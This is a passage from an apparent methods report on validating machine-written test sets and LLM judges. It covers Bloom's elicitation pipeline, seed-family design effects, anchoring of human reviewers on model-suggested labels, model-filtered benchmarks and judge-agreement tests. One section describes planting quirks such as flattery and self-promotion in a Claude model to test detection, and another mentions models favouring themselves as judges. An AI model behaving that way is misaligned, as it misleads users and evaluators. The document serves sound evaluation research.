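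Bloom's "seed" is not an expert case. As Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, explain, it is a configuration file that describes the behaviour to measure, names the model for each stage and sets options such as the length of the conversation. It can include example transcripts but doesn't need any. Bloom then works in four stages:

1. Understanding: a model reads the description and any examples, and writes a detailed account of what to measure and why.
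2. Ideation: a model writes scenarios meant to bring out the behaviour. Each specifies the situation, a simulated user and the target model's instructions.
3. Rollout: a model plays the user and any software tools, and talks to the target model until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its limit.
4. Judgment: a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and a "meta-judge" writes a report on the whole set.

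The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. The scenarios have no pass/fail label, so this figure depends entirely on the judge.

A diversity setting controls what fraction of the scenarios are new. At 0.2, a set of 50 contains ten distinct scenarios, each with four altered versions. In this report's terms, that is ten families of five.

Which model writes the scenarios can change what a test measures. Gupta and colleagues asked four models to write 100 political questions each, and had another model classify them. Grok 4 wrote more questions with a strong Democratic slant than the others, Kimi K2 wrote significantly more with a conservative slant, and GPT-5's were almost all neutral. GPT-5 and Kimi K2 also tended to ask about policy, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 tended to ask for opinions. A target model could therefore look more or less biased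 depending on which model wrote the test.

Adding one example from each side of politics made the questions more partisan in both directions, and web access made them more neutral. Gupta and colleagues write in the main text that the scenario writer's reasoning effort made no meaningful difference, but they report in an appendix that turning reasoning off produced an almost perfect political balance.

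Some results are less sensitive to the scenario writer. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the scenarios for four subject areas and GPT-5.4 for three others. Each family of target models behaved similarly across all seven areas. That is some reassurance, but the two writers never covered the same area, so the study can't separate the writer's effect from the subject's.

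### How well Bloom has been validated

Gupta and colleagues first tested whether Bloom could detect behaviour they had deliberately added. They wrote instructions that gave a Claude model one of ten quirks, such as flattery or defending the dignity of inanimate objects, and ran Bloom on both the altered and the ordinary model. Bloom distinguished the two models on nine of the ten quirks. For defending objects, the elicitation rate was near zero in the ordinary model and about 70% in the altered one. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

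This test was fairly easy because Bloom looked for the behaviour using the same description that the altered model was given to follow. A model that showed the behaviour in a subtler or unexpected form might be harder to catch.

The second test compared judges with people. The researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and had 11 models score them too. They measured agreement with Spearman correlation, which compares how two raters rank the same items. It is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Anthropic published these figures, among others:

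| Judge | Spearman correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 |

Gupta and colleagues point out that Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 probably did best partly because the team had revised the judge's prompt in response to those two models' mistakes. The other models ran with a prompt fitted to those two. But the team finished the prompt before labelling the 40 transcripts, which makes the test much fairer than a score on the data used to fit the prompt.

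Forty transcripts still leave considerable uncertainty. A standard approximation converts the correlation to another scale, adds and subtracts a margin, and converts the result back:

artanh(0.86) ± 1.96 / √(40 − 3) ≈ 0.97 to 1.62

This gives a 95% interval of about 0.75 to 0.92. The true figure is more likely to be below 0.86 than above it, because picking the best of 11 judges inflates the chosen judge's score, just as picking the best of 20 prompts inflates the chosen prompt's score.

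Correlation also doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. If a judge scored every transcript two points too high, its ranking would stay the same, but many more transcripts would reach the threshold of 7. The researchers therefore grouped the scores into low, medium and high, and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people best at the two extremes. This is reassuring for clear cases, but less so for transcripts near the threshold.

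Bloom's ranking of target models was less stable. Gupta and colleagues compared how often four Claude models favoured themselves when asked to act as neutral judges. Sonnet 4.5 almost always ranked as the least biased, but the order of the other three changed considerably with the reasoning effort of the model running the test. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical, was 0.38 across reasoning settings and 0.66 across different numbers of examples.

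Newer versions of Bloom have changed how the tool works more than they have changed the evidence for it. In May 2026, Anthropic transferred Petri, a related testing tool, to an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic also integrated Bloom with Petri. In the resulting version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, users no longer set a diversity number but choose the number of scenarios and name the variations, such as "noise" (a different user name, for example) or "emotional pressure". Five scenarios with two variations each make 15 tests, counting the original scenarios.

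The model that writes the scenarios now also writes the judge's scoring rubric, so a misunderstanding of the behaviour could affect both. Meridian Labs advises users to review and edit these files, but its documentation includes no new comparison with human scores. Its example commands use Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, and *Story Imprinting* (2026) used GPT-4.1 as the judge in its Bloom tests. Neither model was among the original 11 judges. The correlation of 0.86 was measured for Opus 4.1 with the 2025 prompt, so it doesn't transfer to either of them. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) used Bloom only to help write scenarios, and people reviewed every machine-written one.

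### Why 1,000 variants are not 1,000 cases

Even if every label is right, the retailer's 1,000 variants contain much less information than 1,000 separate cases. A target model that gets the 30-day rule wrong will probably fail most of the kettle family, so the retailer learns little from the twentieth kettle answer that it didn't learn from the first few. Gupta and colleagues saw this pattern when they tested five versions of each of ten scenarios, as some scenarios consistently brought out the behaviour and others consistently didn't.

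Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If each family has m variants, and the results of any two variants in a family have a correlation of ρ, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 variants per family and a within-family correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 1,000 variants therefore carry as much information about the average pass rate as about 95 independent cases (1,000 / 10.5).

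The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The last column shows the 95% margin of error if the target model passes 80% of the variants.

| Correlation within families | Design effect | Equivalent independent cases | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | ±2.5 points |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 345 | ±4.2 points |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 95 | ±8.0 points |
| 0.9 | 18.1 | 55 | ±10.5 points |

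A retailer that ignored the families would report a margin of error of 2.5 points when the real one was 8. This margin covers only the choice of cases, not the judge's errors or any wrong labels.

Writing more variants of each seed hardly helps. With 100 variants per seed, the retailer would have 5,000 variants but the equivalent of only 99 independent cases, and at this correlation 50 seeds can never provide more than 100. Adding seeds helps much more. Ten variants of each of 100 seeds would also make 1,000 variants, but these would be equivalent to about 182 independent cases.

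Paraphrases are the variants most likely to keep the seed's label, but a target model will usually give them all the same answer. Because those answers are highly correlated, paraphrases add little information. New scenarios add more, but someone has to label them.

The retailer can calculate the standard error without guessing the correlation. It calculates the pass rate of each family, treats the 50 rates as its data, and divides their standard deviation by √50. If the pass rates vary widely between families, the standard error will be large, however many variants each family contains.

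## Human bulk acceptance and what it misses

The margins of error above assume that every variant has the right label. To check this, the retailer asks its staff to review the 1,000 variants before anyone uses them. It will probably then call the test set "human-validated", but people use that phrase for at least four procedures, some of which find far more errors than others.

### Four procedures with one name

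| Procedure | What reviewers do | What they can find | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind labelling | Label each case without seeing a proposed label | Wrong labels, and cases on which people disagree | Mistakes that all the reviewers make |
| Checking a proposed label | See the label, then accept or change it | Obvious slips | Wrong labels that look plausible |
| Skimming a batch | Look through many cases for bad ones | Garbled text, duplicates, cases off the topic | Most wrong labels |
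| Sampling and accepting the rest | Review some cases and accept all the others | A high error rate in the whole batch | Individual errors outside the sample |

In the variant where the customer has had the kettle for 20 days, the copied label is still "fail". A reviewer who labels it blind has to apply the shop's policy, arrives at "pass", and so exposes the bad label. A reviewer who already sees "fail" on the screen may find it believable, since most answers in this family that agree to returns are wrong. Someone skimming the batch will see a well-written question about a kettle and move on without checking the label.

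Sampling determines only how many cases people read. The retailer still has to decide whether reviewers label the sampled cases blind, check them or skim them.

Published test sets differ in the same way. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), 16 students checked test items that a model had extracted from research papers. They compared each item with its source paper and rewrote or removed the faulty ones. The students were not labelling blind, but the source paper gave them a better basis for judgment than whether an item looked right. The researchers also used 50 warm-up examples to measure the students' error rates.

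In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), five people, including four of the paper's authors, rated 198 answers, a 5% sample, and an LLM judge rated the rest. The judge's scores correlated with the human averages at 0.56 for how technical an answer was and 0.42 for how helpful it was. All 198 answers came from GPT-4o mini, so the sample can't show how well the judge scored other models' answers.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured how many errors people catch when they check a proposed label. The researchers showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the workers had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted the errors.

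The workers caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong table cell. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke the task's rules about which emissions count, although every screen listed those rules. Each rate comes from a handful of tables, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other tasks. But the wrong "fail" on a 20-day return is the kind of error that was hardest to catch, because a reviewer has to apply a rule to see it.

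Small changes to the task had modest effects. Workers who had to supply the right figure for every error they reported missed more real errors but raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, so the retailer has some reason to care who does the reviewing.

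### What a clean sample can show

Suppose the retailer draws 60 of the 1,000 variants at random, and its reviewers find nothing wrong. If a share p of all the variants were bad, the chance of drawing 60 good ones would be about (1 − p)^60. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The retailer can therefore be fairly confident that at most about 5% of the variants are bad, which could still mean about 50 in every 1,000. Dividing 3 by the number of cases checked approximates this upper limit.

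This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every bad case they see. If they catch only a share d of them, the bound becomes roughly 0.049 / d. The table uses two of the catch rates that Beck and colleagues measured, plus a rate of one half.

| Share of bad cases that reviewers catch | Upper bound after 60 clean checks | Bad variants in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.9% | 49 |
| 82% | 5.9% | 59 |
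| 50% | 9.7% | 97 |
| 31% | 15.7% | 157 |

The retailer usually doesn't know its reviewers' catch rate but can estimate it by planting some wrong labels. Larger samples lower the upper bound on the share of bad variants, but slowly. To bring it down to 1%, reviewers who catch every error would have to check 299 variants without finding a bad one. Reviewers who catch half would have to check 598, and at that point the retailer might as well review the whole set.

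The sample also has to be random, because errors often run through a whole seed family. If the retailer reviewed three complete families for convenience, it would still check 60 variants but could miss widespread errors. Even if the labels in 30 of the 50 families were wrong throughout, it would have about a 6% chance of picking three good families.

An overall bound can also hide a bad group of variants. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 variants change a decisive fact, which makes a copied label especially likely to be wrong. A random sample of 60 will contain about 12 of them. If all 12 are fine, the upper bound for that group is still 22%, or 44 of the 200. The retailer would do better to sample these variants more heavily than the paraphrases and to report the results for each kind separately.

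When reviewers find errors in a sample, correcting them doesn't fix the cases that weren't reviewed. If three of the 60 are bad, the best estimate is that about 47 of the 940 unread variants are bad too. Similarly, people reviewed 160 scenarios for Jia and colleagues and found problems in 13. If those 160 were a random sample, about 65 of the other 800 or so probably have problems too.

### How a suggested label changes people's answers

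Most teams assume that reviewers work faster when they are shown a proposed label than when they start from nothing. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a preregistered experiment with 410 online annotators. In the main part, annotators read 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 vaccines and community health in New York, and chose which of 20 themes applied to each. Some worked alone, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions. Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

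Without suggestions, a majority of annotators chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, a majority chose between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen displayed them. The share of GPT-4's themes that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38% when the suggestions were already highlighted. Annotators applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to four excerpts when unaided and to 19 when a list of suggestions appeared beside the text.

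Annotators who saw suggestions were more confident but no faster. They spent 66 to 79 seconds on each excerpt, while those working alone spent 54, although some of the extra time went to answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

The most worrying result for an evaluator is that GPT-4 scored much higher against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues scored the same GPT-4 labels against both sets of human labels, and the average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the aided ones. If the retailer tests a model against labels that the model proposed and reviewers approved, it should expect a similar inflation.

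These themes were open to interpretation, and some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been improvements, so the experiment shows that the labels moved towards the model's but not that they got worse. In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026), the same annotators labelled social media comments about housing both with and without model suggestions. With suggestions, agreement again rose sharply and the mix of labels changed.

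Where experts have agreed on a correct answer, researchers can check whether suggestions also make people more accurate. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 17 clinical research staff recorded the side effects of cancer treatment from patients' notes. Each worked on some notes alone and on others with an AI system's suggestions. The suggestions cut the median time per note from 428 to 242 seconds, and average confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.8 out of 5.

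Agreement among the staff rose much more than their accuracy did. For the severity of current side effects, Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, rose from 0.22 to 0.85 on one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 on the other. The share of correct severity grades rose from 80.0% to 84.3%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.79). Accuracy did clearly improve, from 86.4% to 92.8%, for recording whether a doctor had blamed the treatment for a side effect. Gallifant and colleagues think people anchored on the suggestions, and warn that this could make them overlook the system's errors. Their experiment couldn't separate anchoring from a real gain in consistency.

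In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had raters decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. The researchers focused on the 280 sentences their AI fact-checker was least certain about. Working alone, raters were right 71.3% of the time on sentences the fact-checker got right and 61.5% of the time on those it got wrong.

When raters also saw the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict, they were much more accurate than unaided raters on the sentences it got right (about 85%) but significantly less accurate on those it got wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Showing only the search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy to 79.3% where the fact-checker was right, with no loss where it was wrong. In a later round, with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the verdicts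 and confidence scores made them less accurate overall.

Experts can also defer to wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were correct, to win the radiologists' trust, so the drop may be smaller in ordinary work. Still, it would be a mistake for the retailer to assume its experts will overrule a bad label because they know the policy.

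*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, by Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, did not find a large shift. In this pilot, 18 people marked and labelled events in videos. Suggestions made them 23% faster on average and more consistent, but their annotations matched a human consensus about as well as before. The effect on speed varies with the task. Agreement rose in all four experiments that measured it, so high agreement between reviewers who saw the same suggested label is weak evidence that the label is right.

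People may also add little when they edit a model's labels. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports that the organisers of a 2024 search-engine evaluation found no obvious benefit to having human assessors edit suggested relevance labels over using the model's labels alone.

The retailer could instead have reviewers label a variant first and only then see the proposed label. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset for inferring facts about speakers from what they say, used this order to avoid anchoring. The model's labels were still useful because they sometimes revealed clues that annotators had missed, such as that someone who says "This doesn't look vegetarian!" may well be vegetarian.

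Labelling first takes more work, and teams don't always stick with it. The two annotators for *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) began by checking a model's labels for the emotions in 40 texts, and agreed with 70% to 80% of them. They then tried blind labelling, but went back to seeing the model's labels for the next 160 texts. If blind labelling throughout is too much work for the retailer, the fact-checking experiment suggests showing reviewers the relevant policy and the number of days, but not the proposed verdict, as an easier compromise.

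### Replacing the reviewers with models

A team that finds human review too slow may ask a model to do it. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested how a benchmark changes when models check its labels. A minimal pair is two sentences with one small difference, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". The label marks which sentence is acceptable, and a language model passes if it gives that sentence the higher probability.

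Tang and Qu chose datasets that include every individual human judgment. BLiMP, in English, has 348 sentence pairs with these judgments, from about 20 raters each, and QFrBLiMP, in Quebec French, has 1,693 usable pairs with 12 raters each. They counted a label as unsupported if no more than half of the raters chose the sentence it marked as acceptable. They found 19 unsupported labels in English (5.5%) and 112 in French (6.6%). Some of these may reflect dialect differences rather than mistakes, so "bad label" here means only that the benchmark's preference lacked majority support among raters.

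Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna reviewed the labels. In the forced-choice version, each model chose the more natural sentence of a pair, as the human raters had, and rejected the label if it didn't choose the sentence labeled acceptable. In the rating version, each model scored the two sentences separately on a scale of 1 to 5 and rejected the label unless the sentence labeled acceptable scored higher. The three models also voted as a panel on the forced choices.

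The study had two preregistered phases. Tang and Qu fixed the questions, measures and decision rules for the first phase before they had any output from the reviewing models, and for the second before they tested any target model.

The first phase compared the models with panels of one, three and five people. Tang and Qu shuffled each pair's raters 1,000 times. Each time, they used the first one, three or five raters as a panel and took the majority of the raters left over as the reference. These are the English results:

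| Reviewer | Agreement with the human majority | Bad labels found | Share of rejected labels that were bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 87% | 47% | 16% |
| Three people | 92% | 46% | 26% |
| Five people | 93% | 44% | 32% |
| One model, forced choice | 94–95% | 9–20% | 21–36% |
| One model, rating | 81–90% | 38–52% | 9–19% |

The forced-choice models scored higher on agreement than five people but found far fewer bad labels than one person did. This can happen because nearly all the labels were good. Like a judge that passes every answer, a reviewer that accepted every label would score about 94.5% on agreement and find no bad labels. The ratings flagged about as many of the bad labels as one person did, but they also flagged many good ones.

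The 47% figure is also a reason to take the lower rows of the sampling table seriously, since one careful person may miss half of the bad cases. Adding raters didn't increase the share of bad cases found, probably because raters were often split on these pairs, but it did reduce false alarms. The retailer's experts may do better than people judging what sounds natural, because they have a written policy to apply.

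The comparison is imprecise because there were only 19 bad English labels. The best model reviewer, Gemini with ratings, had an F1 of 0.254 for finding bad labels, compared with 0.239 for one person and 0.331 for a panel of three. The 95% interval for Gemini's F1 minus the panel's ran from −0.304 to +0.150, so the claim that models can't replace a three-person panel got only a "weak pass" on the preregistered test.

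The models did better in French. Forced choice found 38% to 46% of the bad labels, while one person found 50%. The best model reviewer had a higher F1 than one person but a lower F1 than three people.

Tang and Qu later showed the models the proposed label and asked whether most native speakers would agree with it. This found between 28% and 40% of the bad English labels, more than forced choice did, but it also raised more false alarms. No model clearly did better than one person.

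### What a filter removes

If a model reviewer's mistakes were random, they would make a test set smaller and noisier but not easier. The second phase tested this with ten open target models, from 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Tang and Qu compared the pairs that a model reviewer had rejected with those it had accepted, using only pairs whose labels people supported. Their main filter was Gemini with ratings.

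The target models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on the rejected pairs (95% interval 15.8 to 22.1). It was lower for every combination of the ten target models and seven model reviewers, counting the three-model panel as one reviewer. Removing all the pairs that the main filter rejected raised the target models' scores by 5.6 points on average, while removing the same number at random made no difference.

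One French pair shows how this can happen. It contrasts the French word "copinages" with the English loanword "plugs" in an otherwise identical sentence. The benchmark labels "copinages" as the better choice, and 92% of the Quebec raters agreed. Six of the seven model reviewers rejected that label. A filter that deletes this pair removes a sound test that eight of the ten target models fail.

Conversely, half of the English raters disagreed with the label that prefers "James is pleasant to flee from" to "James is apt to flee from", but all seven model reviewers accepted it.

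In French, the main filter deleted 426 pairs, but only 85 of them had bad labels, and it missed 27 of the 112 bad pairs. The target models' average accuracy was 81.9% on the full set, 84.4% when Tang and Qu removed only the labels that people didn't support, and 87.8% with the main filter. In English, where the filter removed only 31 pairs, the human-filtered and model-filtered sets gave the same average score.

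Human reviewers also tend to reject hard cases. In a control that Tang and Qu added later, either one person or a majority of three decided which pairs to reject, and other raters decided which labels had support. Target models did 13.7 points worse on the supported pairs that one person rejected, and 21.7 points worse on those that a majority rejected. The main filter's gap was 19.5 points, which is larger than the one-person gap but similar to the majority gap. Much of the filter's gap would therefore appear with human reviewers too. The forced-choice models had larger gaps, between 27.5 and 32.2 points.

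To test whether the result held elsewhere, Tang and Qu froze the method and repeated it on 756 Dutch pairs from BLiMP-NL. The supported pairs that the main filter rejected were 13.4 points harder for the target models (95% interval 5.4 to 21.1), and filtering raised scores by 1.6 points more than random removal did. The human control was less clear. Each of the seven model reviewers rejected harder pairs than one person did, but for six of them the difference could have been chance. The model-filtered and human-filtered sets also gave almost the same average score.

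The ranking of the target models barely changed across the unfiltered, human-filtered and model-filtered versions in English and French, with at most two of the 45 pairs swapping places. Filtering may therefore do little harm when a team only wants to choose the best of several models. It is a bigger problem when the team needs to know whether a model is good enough to deploy, because filtering raises the absolute score and hides some of the failures.

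Tang and Qu suggest that the reviewing models and the target models prefer the same sentences because they were trained on similar text, but their data can't confirm this. They also tested only grammar and fairly small target models. The effect could be smaller for the retailer, whose labels depend on a written policy, or larger if the model reviewer and the target model misread the policy in the same way.

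In either case, removing variants can change the target model's score. Suppose the target model answers 800 of the 1,000 variants correctly, and a model reviewer wrongly deletes 100 sound variants, of which the target model got only 60 right. The target model's score rises from 80% to 82.2% (740 of 900), although its answers haven't changed. Keeping only the variants on which the judge and the generator agree can have the same effect.

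Tang and Qu recommend sending the cases a model rejects to people instead of deleting them. For the retailer, that means having experts label those variants blind, correcting the wrong labels and keeping the sound variants, however hard they are. The retailer should also draw a random sample from the variants the model accepted, since a forced-choice reviewer like those in the English test would accept at least 80% of the bad labels.

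## Agreement with human raters on held-out cases

Experts also labelled the retailer's 50 held-out cases without help from any model, so these cases are the retailer's best evidence about the judge. The judge agreed with the experts on 82% of them, with a kappa of 0.64. The retailer should check that the cases really were held out before relying on these figures.

### What "held out" has to mean

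A held-out case must come from a seed family that the judge has never seen, and it must not have been used to write, tune or choose the judge's prompt. The expert must also have labelled it without seeing the judge's verdict, because people who see a model's suggestion tend to shift their own answers towards it.

A random split of the variants fails the first condition, which can greatly inflate measured agreement. Suppose 80% of variants have the same correct label as their seed, and a judge has learned only to recognise each family and repeat its seed's label. If the retailer tested this judge on 200 variants drawn at random from the 1,000, it would score about 80%, almost as high as the retailer's real judge. On new families it would have no label to repeat and would be right about half the time.

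Separate seeds can overlap too. If two experts each wrote a case about returning a kitchen appliance late, and one went into the fitting set, the other is not really new. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 300 programming tasks based on real security flaws, deals with this problem by keeping tasks in the same split if they come from the same software project, involve the same flaw or have similar fixes. This makes the splits less flexible, since the 107 tasks from Linux have to stay together. The retailer could group its 100 expert cases by the policy rule they test, then hold out whole groups.

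The held-out answers should also resemble the ones the judge will score. If experts wrote all 50, the test would show how the judge handles experts' prose but could miss mistakes the target model makes that no expert would think of. The retailer should include randomly drawn answers from the target model. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends random sampling.

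### What the agreement figures hide

A judge that passes everything can reach 90% raw agreement with a kappa of zero if human raters pass 90% of the cases. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared the two measures for 21 judge models from nine providers, using about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every judge. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human choice 85% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51.

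Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain most of it. MT-Bench has three labels: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. If raters used all three equally often, they would agree by chance a third of the time, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of

(0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.78

The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The raw agreement figure leaves out every pair that the human raters called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. If a quarter of the human labels were ties and the judge never called one, 85% agreement on the remaining pairs would give a kappa of about 0.42. The retailer would inflate its agreement figure in the same way if it dropped the cases its experts found hard to decide.

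Kappa is also zero for every judge, however good, when all the human labels are the same. This happens with RewardBench, another of the three benchmarks, because the usual way of loading it always puts the better answer first. When Norman and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90. The retailer needs a fair number of bad answers in its held-out set for the same reason, so its split of 25 good and 25 bad is sensible.

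A judge's score on a published benchmark is weak evidence of how well it will do on other tasks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels record which answer people preferred, but 20th on JudgeBench, where they record which answer is correct. Neither benchmark tests how well a judge applies a specific policy, such as a shop's rules on returns.

Norman and colleagues also ran 17 of the judges several times on the same pairs. Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts almost perfectly, scoring 0.992 where 1 means identical results. It also had the strongest position bias, favouring answers in one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. The retailer's judge sees one answer at a time, so order can't affect it, but it could misread a 30-day limit as 60 days and repeat the mistake in every run. Repeated runs are worth doing because an unstable judge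 can't be accurate, but they don't show that a stable judge is accurate. The researchers turned off or minimised the models' reasoning where they could, so judges that reason at length may behave differently.

Neither raw agreement nor kappa shows which way a judge errs. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, two people checked a judge's verdicts on 741 items. Where they agreed with each other but not with the judge, the judge had been too lenient 84 times and too strict nine times. They worked from lists of facts that the judge had drawn up, so they could catch wrong verdicts on listed facts but not facts the judge had left out.

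Overall agreement can also mislead when a team uses a judge to choose between answers to the same question. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* describes a test on 5,000 prompts with four answers each, which GPT-5 scored from 0 to 100. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all the answers, but only 0.27 within a single prompt. Most of the variation was between prompts, since some prompts drew weak answers from every model, and the judge and the reference both gave those answers low scores. That raises the overall correlation but doesn't help to pick the best of four answers.

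The judge picked the best answer for 32% of prompts, compared with 25% for a random choice. It achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought. Part of the problem was that it used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied two times out of three. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking the judge to compare the two answers directly raised its share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%.

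The correlation of 0.86 for Bloom's best judge may have a similar weakness, because it pooled transcripts from 12 different behaviours. The retailer's 82% is limited in a related way: each held-out question has only one reply, so the test can't show whether the judge would choose the better of two replies to the same customer.

### How well the experts agree with each other

A kappa of 0.64 is easier to interpret beside the experts' agreement with one another. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the judge used to detect memorised answers had a kappa of 0.77 with the combined labels of five experts, while the kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. The judge therefore agreed with the combined labels about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

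Comparing a judge with human raters is only useful if the raters agree reasonably well with each other. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two annotators labelled 90 research questions, with a kappa of only about 0.2 between them. The judge did at least as well as a second human, but nobody's labels were reliable enough for that to mean much. Two leading models had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, and relying on that figure would have made the judge look three times as reliable as the human labels could support. The study concludes that its labels need clearer definitions, and that people should reach acceptable agreement on them before anyone tests a judge.

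The average can also hide differences between cases on which human raters agree and cases they contest. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) sorted the items in three benchmarks by how far the human raters agreed, and found that more than a third lacked a high consensus on every criterion. In one benchmark, on code summaries, the judge was significantly worse than a human rater both overall and on the high-consensus items. A judge has a lower standard to meet on contested items, because people agree less with each other on them. The retailer should therefore report the judge's agreement separately for cases on which its experts were unanimous, since mistakes there are the hardest to excuse.

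### The alternative annotator test

Comparing kappas still leaves the retailer to decide how close is close enough. Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test, or alt-test, to give a yes-or-no answer. It needs several people who have all labelled the same cases. Suppose three experts, A, B and C, have each labelled the retailer's 50 held-out cases. The test works as follows:

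1. Leave out expert A. For each case, count how many of the other two experts agree with the judge, and how many agree with A.
2. Give the judge a point if its count is at least as high as A's. Give A a point if A's count is at least as high as the judge's. If the counts are equal, both get a point.
3. Divide each total by 50 to get the judge's share and A's share.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than A's share minus a margin, ε. The margin allows for the judge being cheaper and faster than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers.
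5. Repeat the comparison with B left out and then C, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes overall if it succeeds against at least half of the experts, which here means two of the three.

The choice of margin can decide whether a judge passes or fails with the same verdicts. Suppose the judge and A differ on nine of the 50 cases. B and C both side with the judge on three of these and with A on four, and they split on the other two. The judge gets a point on 46 cases and A on 47, so their shares are 0.92 and 0.94. With a margin of 0.2, the judge's share has to be clearly above 0.74, and it passes (p < 0.001). With a margin of 0.1, its share has to be clearly above 0.84, and it fails (p = 0.07). A judge that passes with the larger margin may be good value for money, but the test hasn't shown that it is as good as an expert.

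The basic test can also approve an uninformative judge when most answers are good. Suppose a held-out set has 45 good answers and five bad ones, and all three experts agree on every answer. A judge that passes everything would lose to each expert on only the five bad answers, so its share would be 0.9 and the expert's would be 1. With a margin of 0.2, it would succeed against all three experts (p = 0.012 each time), although its verdicts carry no information. The same kind of imbalance accounts for some of the high agreement scores of Tang and Qu's model reviewers. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified test for unbalanced labels, and the retailer should use it if its experts pass nearly everything.

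In the paper's own experiments, at least one model passed the test on nine of ten datasets. The experiments tried six models and four ways of prompting, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Showing the model labelled examples generally helped, while asking it to reason step by step did not bring similar benefits. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, so current ones may well do better.

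The test calls for 50 to 100 cases and at least three annotators, although the page for its software, *The Alt-Test*, sets the minimum at two. Many teams still have too few experts. Across 49 studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), the median number of experts who checked the judge was three, and 13 studies had none. For teams with only one expert, Calderon and colleagues describe a variant that compares the judge and other annotators with that expert.

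*AltRA-Test* (2026) does not require every expert to label every case, which is often impractical. It repeatedly resamples the cases, draws a few human labels for each one, and replaces one of those labels with the judge's. If the labels in the mixed panels agree with each other about as well as those in the all-human panels, the judge can stand in for a person. In its experiments, about 100 cases were often enough. Judges passed in about half of the set-ups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

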